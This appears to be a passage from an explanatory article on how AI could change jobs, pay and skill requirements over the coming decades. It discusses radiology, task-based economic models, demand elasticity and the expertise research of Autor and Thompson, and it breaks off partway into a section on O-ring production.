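# AI and the labour market over the next twenty to thirty years: task automation or a change in the skills work requires

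## Tasks, jobs and skills over a working lifetime

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as spotting a tumour on a scan or drafting a contract. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, the best-known form of AI has been the large language model (LLM), a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text and computer code. Economists study how AI affects the labour market, including how many people have jobs, what work they do, what they earn and what skills they need.

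Over the next twenty to thirty years, AI could change a job in two ways, and the difference matters to anyone choosing a course of study. It may take over some of the job's tasks and leave the rest to a worker with much the same training as before. Or the job may keep its title while the knowledge it requires changes, so that someone who qualified in 2026 could not do it in 2046 without relearning large parts of it. Both changes can happen in the same occupation at once. Researchers disagree about how much each will affect most workers, and most of their evidence comes from the United States.

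### Two futures for the radiologist

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, because AI would do those tasks better within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more radiologists. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, and in May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*).

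Hinton was right that software for reading scans would arrive. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, according to Understanding AI's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, and a few products are allowed to operate without a physician looking at the image. But radiologists also advise other physicians and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, argues that doctors who spend less time on scans spend more on their other work, and that the job will last until software can do all of it.

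Rising demand and payment rules also helped radiologists. Their caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made imaging cheaper and faster, though an ageing population and wider health insurance were pushing demand up anyway. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The government could change this rule, so the profession's good decade is weaker evidence about the next three decades than it looks.

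Radiology also shows how a job can keep its name while its training changes. When hospitals brought in CT and MRI, radiologists needed to know more cross-sectional anatomy, and some of the skills for reading conventional X-rays became less important. Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that AI goes further because it begins to do the interpreting as well. A radiologist who works with it has to judge when it is wrong, which means knowing what kinds of patients and images its makers developed it on and what mistakes it tends to make. Doctors who have already read thousands of scans can draw on that experience, but trainees who rely on the software from the first day may never gain it, so Wu suggests that they interpret an image alone before they see the AI's assessment.

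A gap has already opened between generations of radiologists. Issue Number One (2026), a publication at the City University of New York's journalism school, reports that newer radiologists are starting to train with AI in their daily work, while established ones worry that they could lose their jobs because they are unfamiliar with it.

Employment and pay figures for radiologists cannot show whether AI has automated some of their tasks or changed the skills their work requires, because the profession could grow in either case. The two outcomes differ in what hospitals teach trainees and in whether a doctor who finished training in 2010 can keep practising without retraining.

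### Tasks, skills and expertise

A *task* is a unit of work that produces something, such as reconciling an account or reading a scan. An *occupation* is a recognised kind of job, which economists treat as a bundle of tasks. The American database O*NET lists the tasks in about 800 occupations, and much of the research on AI and work starts from that list. A *skill* is a capability that lets a worker perform certain tasks. When a machine takes over a task, workers keep the skill but may find that nobody will pay for it any more.

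In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) distinguish skills, which are broad capabilities like analytical reasoning or dexterity that tend to hold their value, from *expertise*, which is the know-how for a specific task. Expertise earns a good wage only if the task is valuable and few people can do it. They compare school crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both keep people from colliding, but almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, whereas a controller needs two to four years of college-level classes and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship. Crossing guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000.

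If AI mainly changes which expertise is scarce, a worker with sound general skills might catch up through a course or a period of supervised practice. Workers would find it much harder to recover in mid-career if AI reduced the value of general skills themselves, because people acquire those over many years, largely at school.

*Automation* is the transfer of a task from workers to machines or software. Its effect on the training a job requires depends a lot on the tool's design. Acemoglu and colleagues give a hypothetical example about aircraft mechanics, an occupation that employed 161,000 Americans in 2024 at a median pay of $79,000. Suppose an airline buys a system of cameras and sensors that guides an uncertified technician through each repair. People still do the repairs by hand, but the airline no longer has a reason to pay for a mechanic's certificate, and wages fall. Suppose instead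 it buys an assistant that recommends tests, completes the paperwork and draws on a large store of past cases. Mechanics still need their training and can now attempt harder diagnoses, although older mechanics may face competition from juniors who learn faster. The job title stays the same in both cases. In a third version, the tool teaches mechanics to service spacecraft, work so new that it has hardly any existing workers to undercut.

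*Augmentation* is the use of a technology that raises the value of what the worker still does, as the mechanics' assistant might. The word has a different meaning in growth economics, where models write a country's output as Y = F(K, A × L). K is capital, L is labour and A is a number that multiplies labour. A technology that raises A is called "labour-augmenting" because it has the same effect on output as adding workers.

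Augmentation in that sense does not guarantee higher pay. In an invented example, an electrician replaces a manual wire stripper with an electric one and completes fifteen installations a day instead of ten. If the price stays at $100 per installation, daily takings rise from $1,000 to $1,500. If every electrician buys the same tool and competition pushes the price down to $60, takings fall to $900, even though the tool has augmented labour by half. To avoid this confusion, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study of American payroll records, now write "complementary" where they used to write "augmentative". Complementary use therefore means augmentation in the everyday sense.

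### Capability, adoption and effect

Arguments about AI and jobs often confuse three questions: what AI can do, how widely firms and workers have adopted it, and how adoption affects workers. Even a confident answer to one settles little about the others. Hinton, for example, based his employment forecast on AI's capability alone.

At the end of 2026, AI systems write and test software, analyse documents and images, and work as "agents" that carry out long sequences of steps on a computer, often finishing programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI performance on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024, and that by 2025 AI systems matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks.

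Researchers measure an occupation's *exposure* to AI as the share of its tasks that AI could perform or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues devised a widely used scale in 2023. It gives a task 1 point if an LLM alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the LLM would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks. The scale reflects the models of early 2023, so it probably understates what AI can do now.

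AI use may be modest even in occupations that score high on exposure. In a March 2026 analysis, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared scores on the scale with records of how its customers use Claude. Computing and mathematical occupations scored 94% on exposure, but use of Claude at work covered 33% of their tasks. Authorising a drug refill has the maximum score, yet Anthropic had not seen Claude doing it. Legal constraints, missing software or the need for a human check can all limit or prevent uses that are technically possible. The 33% excludes use of competitors' models, so the true gap is narrower, though it would take a great deal of unseen use to close it. Occupations can also rank differently on exposure and use. Several clerical jobs score high on exposure and low on current use, according to a 2026 review of the research by Brookings, a Washington think tank.

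Estimates of adoption run from under a fifth to over two-thirds, mostly because surveys count different things. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their use of AI in the previous two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, gives the results for the winter of 2025–26, while Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, chart newer ones. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, includes a survey of individuals. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The highest recent figure for American firms, in FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), counts businesses that pay for an AI product. It seems to come from customers of the payments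 company Ramp, who are not a cross-section of the economy.

| What the figure counts | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same, weighted by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US firms using AI in any business function | 21 Sept–4 Oct 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
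| US firms with 250 or more employees | Average of six surveys to 4 Oct 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| US individuals using generative AI for work | Nov 2025 | about 41% | Allen |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, as executives report | Published Feb 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US businesses paying for an AI product | Sept 2026 | more than half | FRED Blog |

Changes in the wording of survey questions also make the trend hard to follow. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms only about using AI to produce goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%. When it began asking about any business function, the share jumped to about 18%. The share answering yes is also a poor measure of how much firms use AI. More than two-thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues use AI regularly, but for an average of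 only an hour and a half a week.

The Bureau has twice asked firms how AI changed their total employment over the previous six months. In the survey that ended in February 2026, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey likewise saw no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

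AI has changed tasks more than headcount. Among the American firms using AI, 44% said it supplemented or enhanced work that an employee already does, 10% said it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it had introduced a task that nobody had been doing. AI has taken over tasks at only a small group of firms, but 7.1% of that group now describe the number of tasks as large, up from 2.4% two years earlier. There is less evidence that skill requirements are changing. Among adopters, 15% had trained existing staff, just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills, and 64% had changed nothing about the business in order to use AI. These answers favour the view that AI has so far rearranged tasks within jobs, but they are a poor way to detect a change in skills, because a firm that replaces one kind of graduate with another reports no change in employment.

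### Thirty years ahead, four years of data

Someone who is 25 in 2026 will be 55 in 2056, with perhaps a decade of work left. The schooling they have just finished has to stay useful, or serve as a base for later learning, throughout that time. Measurements of generative AI's effects cover about four years, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and few firms used generative AI for most of that period.

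Brookings gives two reasons to treat early results as weak evidence. Past technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data, because businesses had to reorganise before they could make full use of them. AI also keeps changing, so a sound finding about the current generation of models may not hold for the next. Small effects today could therefore be followed by large ones in the 2040s, though the slow pace of earlier technologies does not make large effects likely. Forecasts for 2050 therefore rest far more on models and expert judgement than on measurement.

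A student who entered an American medical school in 2016, the year of Hinton's remark, and then did a radiology residency of five or six years would have finished in 2025 or 2026, during a shortage of radiologists. A student who enters in 2026 and takes the same path would start practising around 2036 and could still be a radiologist in the 2060s, whether or not the job still involves reading scans.

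## How automating a task changes employment and pay

When a machine takes over some of a job's tasks, the number of people doing that job may rise or fall, and so may their pay. Economists study this with the *task model*, which treats production as a list of tasks and assigns each one to labour or capital (here machines and software), whichever does it more cheaply. Joseph Zeira published an early version in 1998. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used tasks to explain how computers had changed American jobs. Computers had taken over routine tasks, whose steps a programmer can write out in advance, and left people the tasks that call for judgement. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later built the version that most economists now start from.

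### Who does which task

Suppose an hour of labour completes A_L units of a task and costs the wage W, while an hour of machine time completes A_K units and costs the rental price R. A dollar buys A_L/W units from workers and A_K/R units from machines, so a firm automates the task if

A_K / R > A_L / W.

A task can stay with people long after a machine is able to do it, because people may do it for less. For example, a clerk who earns $30 an hour and processes ten invoices in that time costs the firm $3 per invoice. Software that processes a hundred an hour and costs $200 an hour to run does the work for $2 each, so the firm buys it. In a country where clerks earn $15 an hour, processing an invoice by hand costs $1.50, so firms keep their clerks even though they could buy the same software.

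The economy's tasks can be ranked by how great an advantage machines have over people, with the greatest first. Machines do every task up to a boundary, I, and people do the rest. Automation moves the boundary. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), the boundary is where a task costs the same whether a machine or a worker does it, and it shifts as firms gather data that make the machines better. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026), the boundary is a technical limit. Machines would be cheaper than workers beyond it too, but they cannot yet do those tasks. Advances in AI let them do more of them.

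### When wages rise and when they fall

In the simplest version of the model, firms spend the same amount on every task. If machines do 40% of the tasks, their owners receive 40% of national income and workers receive the other 60%, so the labour share is 1 − I. Write Y for output and L for the number of workers. The total wage bill is then

W × L = (1 − I) × Y.

If the number of workers stays the same, a small advance in automation changes the wage by

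% change in W ≈ % change in Y − (rise in I, in percentage points) / (1 − I).

The last term is the *displacement effect*. People have fewer tasks to do, so firms want less labour for a given amount of output. The change in Y is the *productivity effect*. Automation makes output cheaper, so people buy more of it, and firms need more labour for the tasks people still do.

Suppose machines take over one more percentage point of all tasks in an economy where the labour share starts at 60%. Displacement alone would cut wages by 1/0.6 percent, or about 1.7%. The productivity effect would offset part of that loss. If the machines do the work for 20% less, the same spending buys 1.25 times as much of it, and output rises by about 0.22%, since the natural logarithm of 1.25 is about 0.22. Wages therefore fall by about 1.4%. They would rise only if the logarithm of the machines' cost advantage exceeded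 1/0.6, which requires machines to do the work for less than a fifth of what workers cost.

This calculation holds the stock of machines fixed, so firms compete for them and drive up the rental price. If firms can instead get any number of machines at the same price, the result changes sign. Cheaper production gives each firm a profit margin, so firms try to expand. Because the number of workers is limited, firms bid up the wage until the margin is gone. Bastani and colleagues show that under this assumption any automation that saves money raises wages, by the productivity effect divided by 1 − I.

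| Saving on the newly automated tasks | Change in wages, fixed stock of machines | Change in wages, unlimited machines at a constant price |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1.6% | +0.03% |
| 20% | −1.4% | +0.4% |
| 90% | +0.6% | +3.8% |

In both cases the labour share falls from 60% to 59%. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) that automation always lowers the labour share but only sometimes lowers the demand for labour. In American manufacturing, workers' share of value added fell from 74% to 46% between 1981 and 2016, and Acemoglu and colleagues attribute part of that decline to automation. New tasks for people push the share back up, by amounts given in a later section.

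Bastani and colleagues calibrated their model to the European Union to study government budgets. In their main scenario, machines take over a further 5% of tasks in the market sector and 2.5% in public services, saving 20% on each. Output grows by 12% and wages rise. When they hold the stock of machines fixed instead, wages fall. A fixed stock seems to better describe the first few years after an invention, while a flexible stock seems to better describe the next two or three decades. However, a worldwide rush to buy chips and electricity could keep machines expensive for longer than a model of a small economy allows.

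The model also assumes that everyone finds work and that all workers are alike, so it cannot show unemployment or differences in pay between workers. Average pay could rise while the clerks who used to process invoices earn less for the rest of their careers.

In a model by Farboodi and colleagues, data from past production make machines better at tasks they already do and let them take on new ones. The first effect raises output without taking tasks from people, so wages grow at first. Later, unless tasks substitute for one another very easily, the shrinking share of work left to people cancels the gain and wages stop growing. If the model is right, rising wages in one decade would be poor evidence about wages in the next.

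### So-so automation

The first row of the table shows what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation. A machine that is 2% cheaper than a worker is worth installing and displaces as many people as one that is 90% cheaper, but it adds almost nothing to output. Supermarket self-checkouts and automated telephone menus are common examples. Workers lose more from a mediocre machine than from an excellent one that automates the same tasks. But an excellent machine is also likely to take over more tasks, so rapid progress in AI could still lower wages.

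Firms may automate tasks when doing so wastes resources. This can happen when workers earn a *rent*, meaning pay above what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour and could earn $25 in another job, and a machine can do the same work for $35. The firm saves $5 an hour by installing the machine, but the economy spends $35 an hour to free up labour worth $25 elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do target high-rent tasks for automation, and that this reduces workers' earnings.

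### Demand for a single product

The wage equation describes a whole economy, but people choosing a career want to know about one occupation or industry. There, the effect of automation depends on the *elasticity of demand*, ε, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

Imagine an industry with 100 workers in which automation removes 30% of the labour needed per unit. Labour is the only cost, the machine is free, and competition makes the price follow the cost, so the price also falls by 30%. Customers then buy 0.7^(−ε) times as much as before. Each unit needs 0.7 times as much labour, so

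employment = 100 × 0.7 × 0.7^(−ε) = 100 × 0.7^(1−ε).

| Elasticity of demand | Units sold (100 before) | Workers (100 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 84 |
| 1 | 143 | 100 |
| 2 | 204 | 143 |

Automation destroys jobs in this industry if the elasticity is below 1 and creates them if it is above 1. The amount of labour the machine saves affects only the size of the change.

These assumptions are favourable to workers. If the machine costs money and unit cost falls by only 10%, employment drops to 86 at a demand elasticity of 2, and the elasticity would have to be about 3.4 to keep all 100 people in work. This is an example of so-so automation within a single industry. If labour is only half of the cost, the price falls by 15% and employment at an elasticity of 2 ends at 97. A firm without competitors might keep its price the same, in which case it would sell no more than before and need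 only 70 workers.

The formula also fails if the machine does all of the work, since extra sales then create no jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, the lift operator, had largely disappeared by 2010 because of automation. Several others, such as boarding-house keepers, disappeared because people stopped wanting the service.

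### Cotton, steel and cars

Bessen also tested the argument about demand against up to two centuries of American records for cotton cloth, steel and motor vehicles. If each worker makes A units and competition sets the price at the wage divided by A, a 1% rise in A changes employment by ε − 1 per cent, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Bessen estimated how demand per person responded as output per hour grew, and used this to calculate the elasticity at the beginning and end of each series. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017), a longer draft of the study, gives the growth rates.

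| Industry | Elasticity at the start | Elasticity at the end | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | 2.9% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | 2.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | 1.4% |

By these estimates, a 10% rise in output per worker would have raised employment in cotton by about 11% in 1810 but cut it by almost 10% in 1995. Bessen's explanation is that people have many uses for cloth and value some more than others. When cloth was expensive, a family bought a first set of clothes and little else. As the price fell, the family bought more clothes, and eventually curtains, until few uses were left that were worth paying for. Over the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton rose nearly thirtyfold but consumption rose a hundredfold, so employment grew.

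Employment in American cotton and synthetic textile mills fell from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, and employment in steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. In a draft paper, Bessen attributes 71% of the textile jobs lost since 1950, and 80% of those lost in steel, to productivity growing faster than demand. He attributes only 35% of the textile jobs lost since 1995 to this, because by then imported clothing was replacing clothing sewn in America from American cloth.

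Bessen's individual estimates are rough, as he says, but the shift from high to low elasticity is large enough that it would remain even if they were considerably off. The main estimates use only output per hour to explain demand, so they cannot separate the effect of lower cloth prices from that of higher customer incomes. The curves fit the data very closely, but a close fit is easier to get with long series that mostly move in one direction. Three manufacturing industries are also a small sample for predicting what will happen in accountancy or nursing.

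A second test in Bessen's draft covers more of the economy. Bessen reasoned that computers should have reduced employment mainly in manufacturing, because demand for manufactured goods had become less elastic than demand for most services. Between 1984 and 2007, computer use was associated with employment losses of about 3% a year in manufacturing industries and gains of about 1% a year elsewhere. But when Bessen allowed each industry its own underlying growth rate, the gains outside manufacturing became losses, though clearly smaller ones than in manufacturing. The test therefore provides weaker support for the claim that computers create jobs in services than for the claim that they do more harm to employment in manufacturing.

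AI could increase employment in markets that still resemble cotton cloth in 1810, where demand was far from saturated and lower prices could raise sales enough to create jobs. Radiology, with its rising caseloads, may be one such market. Legal work may be another, since the number of paralegals grew as software that searches documents for evidence in lawsuits spread widely. Demand for many other services may be closer to saturation, and nobody has estimated how much demand responds to price for most of the work that AI now does.

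Bessen limited the argument to the ten or twenty years after 2019. Beyond that, demand that is growing now could level off, as demand for cloth did, and AI might replace whole occupations. The forecast also depended on AI doing badly at many of the things people do, which was a safer assumption in 2019 than it is in 2026. A student who starts a degree this year will spend most of their career beyond the period Bessen's argument covers.

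People whose skills a machine replaces can lose pay even when employment grows. In Britain, weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, while the mills hired children and unmarried women for work that needed little training. In the United States, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018, but their average earnings fell relative to other workers'. Ride-hailing apps had removed the need to know the streets, so almost any adult with a car and a smartphone could do the job.

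In the 2019 journal version of *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen concludes that automation might not cause mass unemployment but may force workers into new industries and occupations that need different skills.

### Five kinds of technology

Automation is only one way a new technology can change a job. Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five categories. All five raise output per hour, but they differ in how they affect the value of workers' expertise and labour's share of income.

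| Category | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a manual one | Up or down | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Up or down | Little change |
| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Down | Down |
| Expertise-levelling | A clip-on meter that reads blood oxygen | Up for newcomers, possibly down for established workers | Up or down |
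| New-task-creating | Computer networks and fibre-optic cable | Up | Up |

The first two rows are ambiguous because the price may fall far enough to outweigh the extra output, as it did for the electrician with the new wire stripper. *Expertise-levelling* technologies let people with less training do work that others used to do. Measuring blood oxygen once required someone to draw blood, a laboratory technician to analyse it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. A medical technician can now read the level off a device. The medical technician gains, and the people who used to do the work lose unless they can move to harder cases.

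In this scheme, only technology that creates new tasks counts as "unambiguously pro-worker". When builders began putting computer networks into offices, somebody had to learn how to plan and maintain them. Demand for trained people rose, and there were no established network installers for the newcomers to undercut. The new task has to require real expertise, though. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. Some had new titles, but people could learn the work quickly, so it paid little, and automation now threatens many of these jobs.

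Acemoglu and colleagues believe that companies invest too little in AI that creates new tasks, but they don't measure this and call their assessment informal. They accept that such tools may be harder to build or less profitable. They also accept that a manager has little reason to invest in workers' abilities if they expect artificial general intelligence (AI that could do nearly all economically valuable work) within a few years.

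But they put more weight on incentives. Rents give managers a reason to make workers easier to replace even if output suffers, and conflict with a union gives them another. The largest AI companies have built their businesses on selling automation software to other firms, and start-ups that depend on those companies' platforms and customers tend to do the same. Computer scientists have long tried to build machines that outperform people at every mental task, which draws money and talent away from tools that help people do new things. The proposed remedies include public investment in AI for schools and health care, changes to a tax code that favours machines over workers, and looser licensing rules for occupations.

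The economist Joshua Gans objects that the label "pro-worker" is unclear. Acemoglu and colleagues define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. But a tool that gives more people an ability also makes that ability less scarce, and so less valuable. Gans points out that education does the same. Literate people did very well when few others could read and write, and universal schooling ended their advantage. By the logic of the table, mass literacy would be only ambiguously good for workers, a conclusion few people would accept.

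New tasks avoid the contradiction for a while, because at first nobody has the expertise, so no one's skills can become less scarce. The contradiction returns once the first generation has trained and the next wants to join it, as Acemoglu and colleagues admit. Gans's comparison with schooling therefore seems right, and it shows that the dispute is partly about which workers to count. A tool that lets nurses do some of a doctor's work helps nurses and people who might become nurses, but it may leave doctors worse off.

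Gans also doubts that anyone can sort technologies into these categories in advance. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an AI tool that diagnoses each pupil's difficulties and suggests lesson plans to the teacher as pro-worker. The tool might make skilled teachers more effective, or it might let people with less training teach well, which would make it expertise-levelling. Their own examples support Gans's doubt. They see little technical difference between an app that coaches cleaners and the one Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, and they cannot say which use employers will prefer.

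Gans's last complaint is that the policy proposals do not follow from any identified market failure. The complaint is fair for some proposals, such as encouraging competition or building up AI expertise in government, but less so for taxes. If a government taxes labour more heavily than capital, as most European countries do, a firm may replace a worker with a machine even when the machine costs more before tax. Acemoglu and co-authors argued in 2020 that the American tax system had encouraged too much automation in this way. Governments could correct this by taxing labour and capital more equally, without first deciding which technologies are pro-worker.

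## Why the tasks that remain matter

Two occupations can lose similar tasks to machines and end up with opposite changes in pay. The basic task model, in which firms assign each task separately to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply, cannot easily explain this. Most jobs combine difficult tasks with easy ones, and Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that a worker's prospects therefore depend on which kind machines take over.

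Their main example is a pair of American office jobs. In 1980 accounting clerks and inventory clerks both spent much of the day on routine tasks, and computers later took over many of those tasks in both jobs.

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
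| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks lost simple tasks such as filing and arithmetic, and kept the harder work of reconciling accounts and solving problems. Their number fell by 32%, while their pay, after inflation, rose by 39%. Inventory clerks, who were better paid than accounting clerks in 1980, lost the calculations involved in pricing and tracking stock, and kept the counting, weighing and stocking. Their number rose by 175% and their pay fell by 13%.

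### A job's hardest remaining task

Autor and Thompson rank tasks by the expertise they need. In their model, a worker can do every task up to their own level of expertise and none above it. Each occupation consists of several tasks, and one person must do all those that machines do not, so the hardest remaining task sets the entry requirement. Every occupation also includes some generic tasks, such as greeting customers or boxing light items, that anyone can do. Autor and Thompson assume that machines cannot do these.

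Expert tasks can be ranked by difficulty from 0 to 1. With the values Autor and Thompson use to plot their results, a job whose hardest task ranks 0.8 contains 0.8 units of expert tasks and 0.3 units of generic ones. If machines can do every expert task up to rank 0.4, they take over 0.4 of the job's 1.1 units, or 36%. The worker has 57% more time for each of the remaining 0.7 units. Output per worker and pay both rise, but people who couldn't do the job before still can't, because it still requires the task at 0.8.

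When machines reach 0.79, they do 72% of the job and pay is higher still. At 0.8, exposure has barely changed, at 73%, but machines now do the last expert task. Anyone can do the remaining work, so more people enter the occupation and pay drops at once to the level of unskilled work. Someone in such a job could see their pay rise for years until that drop.

Autor and Thompson also say that a job that loses its easy tasks becomes harder to enter, so fewer people qualify. Their equations support a weaker claim, in which the hardest task and the number of workers stay the same and employment falls only relative to jobs that have opened up to everyone. The pool of qualified people could shrink in practice if offices once kept their weaker clerks on filing and arithmetic, but in the model every worker does every task.

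### Forty years of job descriptions

To test the idea, Autor and Thompson identified the tasks each occupation had lost and gained by comparing the US government's 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with the 2018 edition of O\*NET. The two sources describe the same task in different words, so Autor and Thompson used software that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They counted a 1977 task with no close match in 2018 as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 as added. File clerks, for example, stopped punching data onto cards and started entering it into computers.

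They measured expertise by the words in each description. People in a field coin short words for things they often deal with but outsiders rarely do, so an uncommon word that appears mainly in one field is a sign of expertise. "Elasticity" is such a word because it is used mostly in economics, whereas "pernicious" is also uncommon but appears in law, medicine, journalism and fiction. The method underrates a physicist's task of devising ways to test materials, because the description uses ordinary words. It also works badly for managers, whose duties both sources describe vaguely.

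Autor and Thompson studied 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, about three-quarters of the distance from a proofreader to an electrician, pay rose by about 18%. A rise one-tenth that size was associated with a 5% fall in employment per decade. Independently of expertise, occupations whose number of tasks grew by 10% had about 3% higher pay and 14% higher employment. Autor and Thompson conclude that extra tasks raise the demand for workers, while higher expertise requirements restrict the supply.

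These averages hide a lot of variation. Changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the differences in wage growth between occupations. The employment result rests on the tasks that occupations lost. For tasks they gained, the estimate in Autor and Thompson's 2026 lecture slides on *Expertise* is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The averages also don't show how much of the change in pay went to people already in the job and how much came from different people doing it. For example, the clerks who earned $18.17 in 2018 may be different kinds of people from those who earned $13.07 in 1980.

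Another of their tests gives better evidence of cause and effect. For each occupation, they calculated how the expertise it required would change if it lost every routine task it had in 1977. Accounting clerks and payroll clerks earned similar pay in 1980, but losing those tasks would have raised the expertise required of accounting clerks by about two standard deviations and lowered that of payroll clerks by about as much. Pay rose and employment fell, relative to other occupations, in those predicted to gain expertise. The prediction uses only descriptions from 1977, so later events could not have influenced it, but other trends may have affected the same occupations.

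Autor and Thompson concede that the accounting clerks can be explained another way. Software made each clerk more productive, and firms may have wanted only so much bookkeeping, so they needed fewer clerks. Bessen explained the decline of textile jobs this way, but the expertise model rules it out by assuming an elasticity of demand above one. Average pay could still have risen if firms kept their best clerks. Training for the job should pay off if few people can do the work that remains, but if firms want little of that work, newcomers will compete for a shrinking number of posts. Inventory clerks are harder to explain by demand alone, since a boom in warehousing would by itself have raised their pay.

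Telephone operators and textile machine operators fit the model badly, because their jobs largely disappeared, whereas in the model every job keeps some tasks that only people can do. That assumption may become less reliable as robots improve. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson describe how Amazon's software took over the thinking in warehouse jobs and left workers the physical tasks. The company now plans to replace more than half a million of those jobs with robots. The jobs that remain could be fewer, more technical and better paid.

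### What holds a job together

Autor and Thompson assume that one person does all of a job's remaining tasks. They attribute this to the difficulty of passing work between people. Professionals usually file their own travel expenses, for example, because only they know why they spent the money.

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu point out that employers pay for jobs, not separate tasks, so AI's effect on an occupation depends on how costly it is to separate a task from the rest of the job. If the cost is low, the bundle is weak, and a firm can give one task to AI and keep the person for a narrower job. If the cost is high, the bundle is strong, and AI improves the work but the person keeps the whole job.

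Several things can make a bundle strong. One person may have to take legal responsibility for the whole result, or the tasks may all depend on the same background knowledge. Doing one task can also make someone better at another, as when a nurse washing a patient notices a new rash. Sometimes an employer can judge only the combined result and cannot tell which part went wrong.

In a talk summarised by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, Garicano sorts work into three tiers. The most vulnerable tier is separate tasks whose results are easy to check. Once AI can do such a task unaided, the task's price collapses unless regulation, growing demand or a preference for human service protects the worker. The middle tier is strong bundles, meaning jobs whose tasks are hard to separate. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* gives nurses and store managers as examples. The top tier is work that depends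 on authority and trust, such as that of entrepreneurs and senior managers.

Freelancers are a rough test of the weak-bundle case, because clients often hire them for a single task. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found in 2024 that freelancers' employment and earnings fell in the categories more exposed to generative AI. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) connects this result to the theory. Predicting which salaried jobs will stay intact is harder, because any job that has survived a technology looks strongly bundled afterwards.

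AI can also change which tasks belong to which job without automating any of them. Handing work to a colleague is difficult because the colleague lacks the background, and if AI makes that background easier to pass on, firms can divide the work differently. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that in that case, changes in pay follow changes in a job's most expert task. It also shows that protecting a senior job's bundle of tasks can save that job while eliminating the junior job that used to include the automated task.

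### When one bad task spoils the rest

In some jobs, failing at one task ruins the work done on the others. A well-argued contract is worth little if it names the wrong company. Economists call this "O-ring" production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker with a fixed amount of time and a job whose value is the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together.

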